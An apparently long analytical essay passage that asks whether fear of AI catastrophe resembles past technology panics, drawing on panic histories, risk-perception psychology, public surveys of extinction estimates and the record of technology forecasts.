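Dubèl and colleagues tested the first stage of Orben's cycle on ChatGPT. They surveyed Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750, and used software to score the tone of 2,056 news articles. The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 percent. In a developing panic, both coverage and public opinion should have become more negative. The coverage did not, and after adjusting for people's earlier answers, the researchers found that views of ChatGPT's effect on society had become slightly more positive. The tone of the news people usually read had no detectable effect on their views.

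Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for not finding a panic over ChatGPT. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mainly affects skilled workers instead of children. Journalists and governments may have learned to respond more calmly, or the panic may not have started yet. The respondents were not a random sample, and a question about whether ChatGPT will make society better or worse doesn't measure fear of extinction. Even so, the result counts against the claim that every major new technology sets off a panic.

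Events since then fit the third explanation best. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests against AI in India, Britain and France. They also describe local and national halts to data-center construction, and students who boo mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. Some protesters carry pictures of killer robots, but much of the opposition concerns electricity, water and jobs.

### The argument for staying calm

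The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and that AI is now setting off another. He granted that many technologies have had bad effects and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper clippings about the supposed dangers of new inventions. The writer Daniel Jeffries made a similar case in an online thread about coffee, which kings and queens once feared because coffeehouses seemed to encourage revolution.

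In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, divide each panic about a new technology into four stages. In the first, only specialists know about the technology. In the second, activists, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread alarm. In the third, the alarm subsides as people use the technology and come to like it. In the fourth, the alarmists move on to something newer. In the spring of 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) in the second stage.

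One example is the cheap novel. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for murders and suicides, and one reported that an eleven-year-old had gone to an asylum for repeating lines from a book. The fear subsided as literacy spread and books became cheaper. By 1952 a Vancouver newspaper was lamenting that a third of British children could not read, and it blamed films, television and radio.

Recorded music also caused a panic. The composer John Philip Sousa feared it would destroy the art of singing. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. The American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942, and a poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against it. The union agreed to end the ban in return for royalties. Live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the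 1970s.

The musicians were partly right, since films with sound put most cinema orchestras out of work. Grady and Castro accept that Sousa had a legitimate complaint about copyright. They also say that some feared harms never happened because societies and markets adapted. This concession matters because warnings may have prompted some of that adaptation.

Grady and Castro answer the objection that AI is different by saying that alarmists always make that claim. The technology critic Tristan Harris said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but newspapers had claimed that bicycles drove people insane. His mistake doesn't show that AI is similar to bicycles. Grady and Castro chose books, records and films because, like generative AI, they made new content cheap and plentiful. These are good comparisons for judging the fear that AI will flood the world with bad writing, but poor ones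 for judging the fear that people will lose control of AI.

The two authors advise governments to wait until the last stage of the cycle before passing laws aimed at generative AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, also rejects the idea that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. But Orben quotes David Collingridge, who warned in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that control is slow and expensive. Waiting did little damage with novels, but if a technology could cause extinction or disempowerment, waiting for the last stage could mean acting too late.

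### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Jeffries on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the story about coffee proves only that people have at least once worried about something that didn't happen, which everybody already knew. He compared the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

He then looked for a better argument behind the example. It might be meant to show that technologies seldom go wrong, but the same people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. It might be meant to show that the world never ends, but those two fears were of mass death, not extinction, and mass death has happened before. Or it might be a reminder that confident people can be mistaken. That would refute someone certain of an AI catastrophe, but few people are certain.

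Alexander thought the example might also be meant to evoke other needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. He countered with a list of dangers that people ignored for too long, including tobacco and leaded gasoline. To use the first list as a rule of thumb, a skeptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Nobody has done this, and Alexander suspects it may be impossible even in principle. More examples don't help much if people pick them to fit. Even a past alarm chosen at random would be only slight evidence about the next one, and an alarm chosen because it was needless is almost no evidence.

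He admitted that people on his own side do the same thing when they cite physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as a reason to take superintelligent AI seriously. He also admitted that more than 90 percent of discussion would stop if everyone had to count cases before using a rule of thumb.

Alexander is right that nobody has counted, but the comparison he asks for would not show whether an alarm is evidence of danger. Suppose that 20 of 200 technologies did serious harm, and that people raised the alarm over 12 of those 20 and 60 of the 180 harmless ones. The 60 needless panics would outnumber the 8 ignored dangers, so the skeptic's rule would pass Alexander's test. But 12 of the 72 technologies that caused alarm, or about 17 percent, would have done serious harm, compared with 10 percent of all 200. An alarm should therefore still raise the estimated risk.

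To learn how often people raise the alarm over harmless technologies, someone would also have to count the harmless inventions that frightened nobody, and the Pessimists Archive has no reason to collect those.

### Alarms that were partly right

In *The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 blog post, algon33 argues that most of the predictions in the skeptics' own examples came true. Coffeehouses helped revolutionaries organize, and machines put textile workers out of work. Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and educated people did stop learning epic poems by heart. The post also blames television and the internet for a decline in people's ability to read complex works, a claim that is harder to establish.

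algon33 doesn't claim that the pessimists were right about everything. They got many details wrong and expected more destruction than there was, and he thinks that the benefits of books, looms and coffeehouses easily outweighed the losses. But that is a judgment by people who grew up after the change. Someone who valued recitation, or a settled social order, could look at the present and conclude that the warnings were accurate.

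Critics replied that these examples are hand-picked too. People also predicted that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism, but Satanism has remained a tiny religion. A few forecasts, whether accurate or ridiculous, can't show how reliable pessimists are in general. The post does show why past forecasts are hard to tally, since the same episode can count as a correct forecast if one scores the predicted change, or as a false alarm if one scores the predicted ruin.

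This ambiguity applies to disempowerment but not to extinction, which no later generation could get used to. People born into a world controlled by AI might find it normal, even pleasant, and be amused by the warnings of the 2020s, but their contentment would not show that the warnings had been wrong.

### Fears of ruin are more recent

Fears that a technology will destroy civilization are much rarer than fears that it will corrupt the young. Palladium finds no popular movement of the first kind during the Industrial Revolution, or even in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public paid little attention. Popular fear that technology would end civilization began only after the First World War, when people had seen what industrial weapons could do.

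In a 1932 speech to Parliament, the British politician Stanley Baldwin repeated the common forecast that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and he expected air power to do more of the damage than any other force. Bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo in the Second World War, but the harm fell short of what he predicted. Palladium estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths.

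If this history is right, it undermines the claim that people predict doom from every new technology. A skeptic can cite hundreds of worries about morals, health and jobs, but only a few popular fears that technology would end civilization. Most of those few fears were about weapons or the side effects of heavy industry, which people had good reason to fear even if they exaggerated the danger.

### Who gave the warning, and why

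Recording more about each alarm than whether it came true could make the comparison fairer. *marcel2's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe, including whether several people working on the technology shared the fear. A longer version of the proposal adds a measure of rigor, meaning whether the claim could have survived criticism at the time. The estimated cost was no more than $20,000, but nobody appears to have built the dataset.

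AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes five cases. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Biologists in the 1970s worried that combining the DNA of different organisms might create deadly germs. In 1999 the public feared that a new particle collider might destroy the earth, and physicists wrote reports to show that it would not. The other two cases, sending messages to extraterrestrials and building powerful AI, are still unresolved.

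In the three cases where scientists asked whether their own work could end the world, the feared disaster did not happen. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/5 chance of disaster in the next case. This is not a serious estimate, because three cases are very few and a disaster of this kind might have left nobody to record it. But it shows that past cases offer little reassurance once the reference class is narrowed from all technology panics to these three.

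The table compares several alarms by who raised them and on what grounds:

| Alarm | Who warned | Grounds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio crime dramas, 1930s and 1940s | Parents and a pediatrician | Observation of several hundred children | The worry moved on to newer media |
| Recorded music, early 20th century | Composers, musicians' unions, newspapers | Threatened jobs, dislike of jazz | Some lost work, royalties, more live music |
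| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Biologists doing the research | A plausible mechanism but no data | Mostly safe experiments under strict rules |
| "Grey goo", 1986 to about 2005 | A pioneer of nanotechnology, then the media | A thought experiment | Nobody built the machines |
| AI catastrophe today | AI researchers, company heads and outsiders | Theory and tests of existing models, with no agreed way to calculate the risk | Unknown |

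AI differs from the older media panics in the two columns that matter most. The pediatricians and parents who worried about radio did not build radios, and neither Sousa nor the newspapers that blamed jazz made phonographs. Even Kitson (2026), whose column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* mocks fear of AI, grants that warnings from the technology's own architects are new, though the biologists' case shows that such warnings have a precedent.

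### Grey goo

The closest match to the fear of AI may be the fear of "grey goo". In just two paragraphs of a 1986 book, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed all life on earth. The idea later became a media event, and the future King Charles asked the Royal Society to look into nanotechnology. The society concluded that such machines were too far off to concern regulators. Kitson reports that by 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the term "grey goo".

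Fears about nanotechnology resembled fears about AI in more than the scale of the predicted disaster. An expert warned that the technology could multiply beyond human control, and the warning led to proposals for international restrictions. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of an arms race, wanted a single international body to control development, and expected the technology within about ten years. Some people who worried about nanotechnology, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, later worried about AI.

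Grey goo is a fair example of intelligent people working out a disaster in detail and getting the future wrong. They wrongly expected self-copying machines soon, but the engineering proved far too difficult, so nobody learned whether the machines would have been as dangerous as Drexler imagined. AI companies, by contrast, already sell capable systems and keep improving them. A skeptic can still argue that an AI able to overpower humanity is as imaginary as Drexler's machines, but should be able to say what will stop AI progress, since nanotechnology stalled for identifiable reasons.

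### Wiener and the builders

Experts were warning about intelligent machines long before there was an AI industry. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, reprinted from the Pessimists Archive, describes the warnings of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In an unpublished 1949 article, he wrote that machines would do what people asked for instead of what they should have asked for. In a 1959 speech, published as a paper in 1960, he warned that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought that as machines became more capable, they would be more likely to end up dominating people.

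Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own, and puts out only what people have put in. Yet his checkers program had learned to play better than he did.

The Pessimists Archive counts Wiener's warning as a failed prophecy. That judgment is premature, because he tied the danger to the machines' ability, not to a date, and the computers of 1960 could not have dominated anyone. However, he also expected mass unemployment from automation, and more than sixty years passed without the takeover he feared. His case shows that an expert can see a problem decades before it could become urgent, so people should be cautious about treating an expert's alarm as a sign that disaster is near.

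Luccioni and LaCroix argue that today's warnings about AI deserve less trust when they come from inside the industry. In Cohen's account of moral panics, the alarm comes from outsiders who want to suppress something. With AI, they say, company heads, chief scientists and investors lead the alarm while asking for money, electricity and looser environmental rules. They call this an inversion of the usual pattern and, like Philip Ball, see it as self-promotion.

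A marketing motive can't explain Wiener's warnings, because he had no AI product to sell. It fits executives better, but a danger they have a commercial reason to talk about could still be real. Their conduct is more informative than their words. The biologist Paul Berg halted one of his own experiments after colleagues persuaded him to, and in 1974 he led a committee that asked for a moratorium on certain work with recombinant DNA. Researchers complied. According to AI Impacts, Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible without data. A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when the people who give it also give something up than when it comes from a company that carries on as before, though Berg's case shows that even a sincere warning of this kind can be mistaken.

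## How people judge new and dreaded hazards

Psychologists have studied why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill far more. Their findings may explain many past panics, and they suggest a reason to discount the fear of AI. People may fear AI because it is new and easy to picture going terribly wrong, whether or not there is good evidence that it will.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

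*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants scored the total risk of each item, giving the least risky a 10 and an item twice as risky a 20. Others scored the benefits in the same way. Participants also rated the risks on nine seven-point scales. Five of the scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed to it and scientists each understand it, and how far people can control it. The other four covered how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

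Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, people tended to think that scientists understood the newer risks less well. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions that account for many correlated ratings, to reduce the nine scales to two factors. In 1987 Paul Slovic reported in *Science* on a larger version of the study, with 81 hazards and 18 scales, and it again produced two main factors. The first, "dread", combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and the feeling of dread itself. Hazards score high on the second, which Slovic called "unknown risk", if they are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

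Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale in the original set. The League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, and so did a group of students. A panel of professional risk assessors put it twentieth. The table gives the rankings for a few of the hazards, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
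| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 29 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year. Lay people knew more about those numbers than their rankings suggest. The League members and the students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of any hazard in an average year, but they ranked it first because they thought a disastrous year could be far worse.

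This gap between experts and the public persists. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and rate medical X-rays and radon gas as more risky. The article attributes the difference partly to how directly people benefit from a technology and how much they trust those who manage it. *What makes risk acceptable?* repeated the 1978 study almost forty years later with a more diverse group of Americans. It notes that nuclear power still often feels less safe than driving, although cars kill and injure many more people.

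The two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, don't describe every hazard equally well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analyzed Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine ratings did not always group into those two factors. The ratings may not do so for AI either.

### Probability neglect and availability cascades

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a related habit "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. His evidence included an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, students would pay $1 and $18. Probability affected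 their answers much less when they faced pain than when they faced losing money. If people react to the prospect of extinction as these students did to the shock, someone who thinks AI has a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone may be nearly as frightened as someone who puts the chance at one in ten.

PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* summarizes a German survey that asked 1,100 people about 71 things AI might do in the future. People tended to see AI as risky and of limited benefit. Their ratings of risk and benefit explained over 96 percent of the variation in how they valued the scenarios, while the judged likelihood of a scenario had no significant effect. This isn't probability neglect, because a person can reasonably think that an AI war would be terrible without thinking that one is likely. Neglect would appear in how much people would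 give up to prevent the war, which the survey did not measure.

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. Students and League members who estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma. In 1999, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran argued that when people talk about a danger, others find it easier to bring to mind, believe in it more and talk about it in turn. Doubters may keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

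One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Residents' protests and heavy news coverage from 1978 on led the government to move hundreds of families and helped bring about a costly national cleanup law. Kuran and Sunstein held that the evidence of harm to residents' health never justified the scale of the response. The debate over recombinant DNA was somewhat similar, in that scarier scenarios got wider publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

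The experiments on memory and judgment are good evidence for the availability heuristic. The evidence for cascades is weaker because it consists mostly of cases chosen as examples. A cascade can also spread a true belief, so finding one does not show that the fear behind it is mistaken. People can pay too little attention to a risk as well as too much. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause great public concern, but its framework also allows for social processes that dampen concern.

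### The debunking argument

Philosophers call an argument "debunking" if it attacks a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. A skeptic can use this research to make such an argument about AI risk. AI is new, and even specialists don't fully understand how it works. Ordinary people have little control over its development, and the worst outcomes described would kill everyone. AI should therefore score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. If it does, the skeptic argues, people will find claims about its danger more convincing than the evidence warrants, and anyone estimating the risk should lower their estimate to correct for this.

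*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), an analysis of a national survey by the Pew Research Center, notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to find others threatening too. Someone's fear of AI may therefore reflect a general wariness of technology more than the danger AI poses.

But applying these general findings to AI is largely an inference. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the main influences on how risky people think AI is. It also finds a lack of systematic research on how people form those views, the process the debunking argument makes a claim about.

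### How afraid people are

Surveys mostly find that AI is not among the public's greatest fears, which suggests that it does not set off dread in the way nuclear power did. The research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and reports in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence Wave 2* that 37 percent worried about AI "only a little bit" and 19 percent not at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that most people favor strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low among public concerns. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that Americans see both risks and benefits in AI.

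Even people who are concerned about AI tend to worry more about its other harms than about extinction. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name possible causes of human extinction, without suggesting any. Climate change came up in 58 percent of the replies, nuclear weapons in 42 percent, pandemics in 37 percent and AI in 9 percent. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about present harms such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings did not distract them from those harms. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in BusinessWorld, found that 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

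These results are hard for the skeptic to explain. Losing a job is a familiar kind of harm, and people fear it from AI more than they fear extinction, which is the most dreadful and least familiar outcome. Rethink Priorities also found that worry about AI had been rising since 2023, even as more people got used to chatbots. If novelty were the main cause, worry should have fallen. A skeptic could reply that AI companies keep releasing new systems, so the novelty never wears off, or that constant news coverage has produced a cascade. Both are possible, but the skeptic would need evidence for either beyond the fact that people are worried.

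### Dread can be reasonable

Treating dread as an error is also a problem, because one of its ingredients is a hazard's potential for catastrophe. Of the two factors, dread was much the better predictor of how risky lay people thought a hazard was. Someone who rates nuclear weapons as more dreadful than bicycles is partly making a correct judgment that nuclear weapons could kill more people. Slovic himself did not conclude that the public was irrational, because he thought lay people had a broader idea of risk that included legitimate concerns missing from the experts' assessments.

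Average yearly deaths are a good measure of the danger from cars, which kill similar numbers every year, but not of a hazard that may do little harm for decades and then kill millions. Judged by yearly deaths, nuclear weapons have been far safer than swimming pools since 1945. Human extinction caused by AI would be an extreme case of such a hazard, so a low current death toll from AI can't show how dangerous it is.

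The rest of the skeptic's case is about unfamiliarity and vividness, which are less directly connected to real danger. But if they would make people equally afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, the fear is no reason to raise or lower the prior probability of catastrophe.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman questions whether people misjudge risks as badly as all this implies. Many scholars, he notes, attribute the public's odd priorities to biases and ignorance that distort its sense of how large risks are. He had about 3,000 Americans compare pairs of risks drawn from a list of 100, and their judgments of which killed more people correlated closely with the real figures (0.82). What they wanted the government to do depended more on whether they thought the victims deserved protection and the problem was the government's business. However, those risks had a record of deaths,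 so the result may not carry over to a danger that has never killed anyone.

### Errors in the other direction

Psychologists have found at least as many ways that people underestimate dangers like AI catastrophe as ways that they overestimate them. Most people think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others. In a study by Neil Weinstein, students rated their own chances of divorce, illness and other troubles as lower than their classmates'.

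People also neglect scale. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Neglect of scale concerns how much people care about a disaster, not how likely they think it is, but someone who neglects scale in this way may respond to extinction as if it were only a little worse than a bad earthquake.

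People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and asked for its value five years later. The index would exceed 20,000 if the trend continued, but most answers were far too low. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI will expect too little from it if it improves at a steady percentage rate.

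People easily dismiss small risks that add up. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) discuss why people often fail to protect themselves against rare but severe hazards. They had studied seat belts in the 1970s, when few Americans wore them. About one in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a death, a risk that hardly seems worth buckling up for. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, though, the chance of being killed is roughly 1 percent. Only 10 percent of the people who saw the single-trip figure expected to use seat belts more, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the lifetime figure.

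The availability heuristic can also lead people to underestimate a danger. People overestimate tornadoes because they can remember examples, so they will tend to underestimate anything that has never happened, such as human extinction. Films about killer robots may offset this by supplying imaginary examples, but they may also make an AI catastrophe seem like fiction. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

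### Lay people and specialists

Nearly all of this research is about lay people, whereas many of the warnings about AI come from people who build or study it. They are much more familiar with the technology, so unfamiliarity should add less to their worry. Many also work for AI companies and own shares in them. If direct benefits make people more relaxed about a technology, as the Bulletin's article suggests, these jobs and shares should make them less worried.

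Specialists have biases of their own, and people who are already worried may be more likely to take up the subject. The risk assessors had an advantage over the League of Women Voters because they had good statistics on how many people each hazard killed. AI researchers have no such statistics for estimating the chance of extinction. They know today's models well, but nobody has built the much more capable system they are worried about, so it is unfamiliar to them too.

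### Two percent or one in 30 million

Survey estimates of the probability of extinction vary widely. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate after the event was 70 percent. However, that question also covered severe disempowerment and assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded. People who choose to attend such a talk are also not typical of the public.

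Naming a specific cause of human extinction can make people more concerned about it. In 2023 YouGov found that 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but more were concerned when the question mentioned a specific cause such as AI. Any chance that AI ends the human race is part of the chance that something does, so people should not be more concerned about extinction from AI than about extinction from any cause.

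The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022, also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, close to what the tournament's forecasters and experts had said. The institute then asked the same group again, but first listed the probabilities of ten events, including heads or tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It also asked people to answer by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the earlier estimates.

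*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director. His explanation is that most people have little feeling for the difference between 2 percent and one in 300,000, since both just mean "unlikely" to them. He cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15 percent.

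The lower figures may not reflect people's real opinion. The second version changed both the answer format and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Both medians were also just below the probability of the rarest event on the list. When a follow-up left out the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still available, and they may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. A figure of 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend, because it has to cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

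Comparisons with known risks can improve an estimate, and they don't always lower it. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. Showing people comparison risks tends to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but it doesn't make their answers on different scales more consistent. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the second version on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to thinking about probabilities and might be harder to sway.

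A public estimate that can shift by a factor of several hundred thousand is useless as evidence about the size of the risk, whether a skeptic is quoting one in 30 million or a campaigner is quoting 15 percent.

### How large a correction

None of these studies shows how much to discount an estimate of AI risk. The League members who ranked nuclear power first weren't estimating the probability of a disaster, so the gap between first and twentieth place can't be converted into a discount. There is also no agreed size for the biases that lead people to underestimate such a danger, and it isn't clear whether they cancel out the biases that lead people to overestimate it, or which kind is stronger.

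The research justifies giving public fear very little weight as evidence. How much this changes an estimate depends on how much weight the fear had before. Suppose someone starts from the 4.5 percent that Laplace's rule gave for a class of twenty dangerous technologies, and thinks widespread alarm is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as it is if AI will not. The alarm would raise her estimate to 19 percent. If she then learns from the psychologists that people would be alarmed in 80 percent of the dangerous cases and 70 percent of the safe ones, the alarm should raise it only to about 5.2 percent. Someone who never counted public fear as evidence, and who bases her estimate on how AI systems are trained and how they behave in tests, has no correction to make. She may still have found a frightening argument more convincing than a dull one of equal quality, but she can find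 out by checking the argument.

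## The record of forecasts about transformative technology

Many warnings about AI come from specialists who give dates and probabilities. Skeptics reply that experts habitually expect a new technology to arrive sooner, and change more, than it does. They conclude that people should discount any forecast that AI will transform the world within a decade or two, as well as forecasts of disaster, which assume that powerful AI will arrive.

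This argument works only if the errors run mostly in one direction. If forecasters predict dates that are too late about as often as dates that are too early, their record is a reason to take a wider range of dates seriously, including dates earlier than the ones they give.

### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and later a Nobel laureate in economics, is the standard example of an overoptimistic AI forecaster. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, nearly thirty years later than predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1985 computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation or tidy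 a room. The statistician I. J. Good also wrote in 1965 that someone would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000, and that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues against AI doom by pointing to the sixty years since Good's forecast. He says that no system has ever kept improving itself without human help, and that current models are narrow statistical products. The delay refutes Good's date, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism Good described, because a machine can't speed up AI research until it is good at it, and for most of those sixty years none was. The description of current models as narrow was out of date within a year, as AI's 2026 results in mathematics showed.

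In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 a California laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. Low funding explains part of the delay. A US government plan of 1976 set out several levels of spending, and funding later fell below the lowest, at which the planners expected no working plant at all. A lack of money is unlikely to delay AI in the same way.

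Driverless cars are the most recent case. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, expected the share to double every year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027.

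Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, whereas Zimmer was wrong mainly about how fast a working machine would spread. Some cars were already carrying passengers without a driver while their national share was still tiny. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company has to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city. Eric Drexler's self-copying machines are a third case, because nobody has built one.

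### Counting hits and misses

Anyone can pick out a few failures, so some researchers have collected forecasts in bulk and graded them.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Armstrong and Sotala also reported in 2012 that experts' dates looked no different from those of amateurs. AI Impacts later traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and the pair accepted the correction. Many of the predicted dates had not yet come, so the collection shows how far ahead forecasters tended to place human-level AI, but not how often they were right.

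*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether more recent surveys continue the habit of placing AI about twenty years away. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2061, and those surveyed in 2023 gave 2047, so the forecast distance shrank from 45 years to 24. The date moved fourteen years earlier between the surveys, whereas it would have moved seven years later if researchers always placed AI twenty years away. The respondents were evidently reacting to something, though they may have overreacted.

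For technology in general, the most useful review is by Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and colleagues, who in 2013 tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event later than it happened as earlier. This weakens the skeptic's argument, which depends on forecasters consistently expecting events too early. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than forecasts about other technologies, but the data did not explain why.

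In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel to grade the list in 2002, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. Among the forecasts about computing and communications, the share was about 80 percent.

Popular futurists have done much worse. The engineer Dan Luu graded the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were specific and old enough to check. Ray Kurzweil got 7 percent right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual annual increase at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States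 and 0.3 worldwide.

Luu attributes the poor forecasts to reliance on one big idea, such as exponential growth, and shallow knowledge of each subject. People who knew their field deeply did better. For example, the programmer Steve Yegge got half of his predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan got all of his right, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims, as the skeptic recommends. But Luu chose these forecasters from memory and warns that this could bias the comparison.

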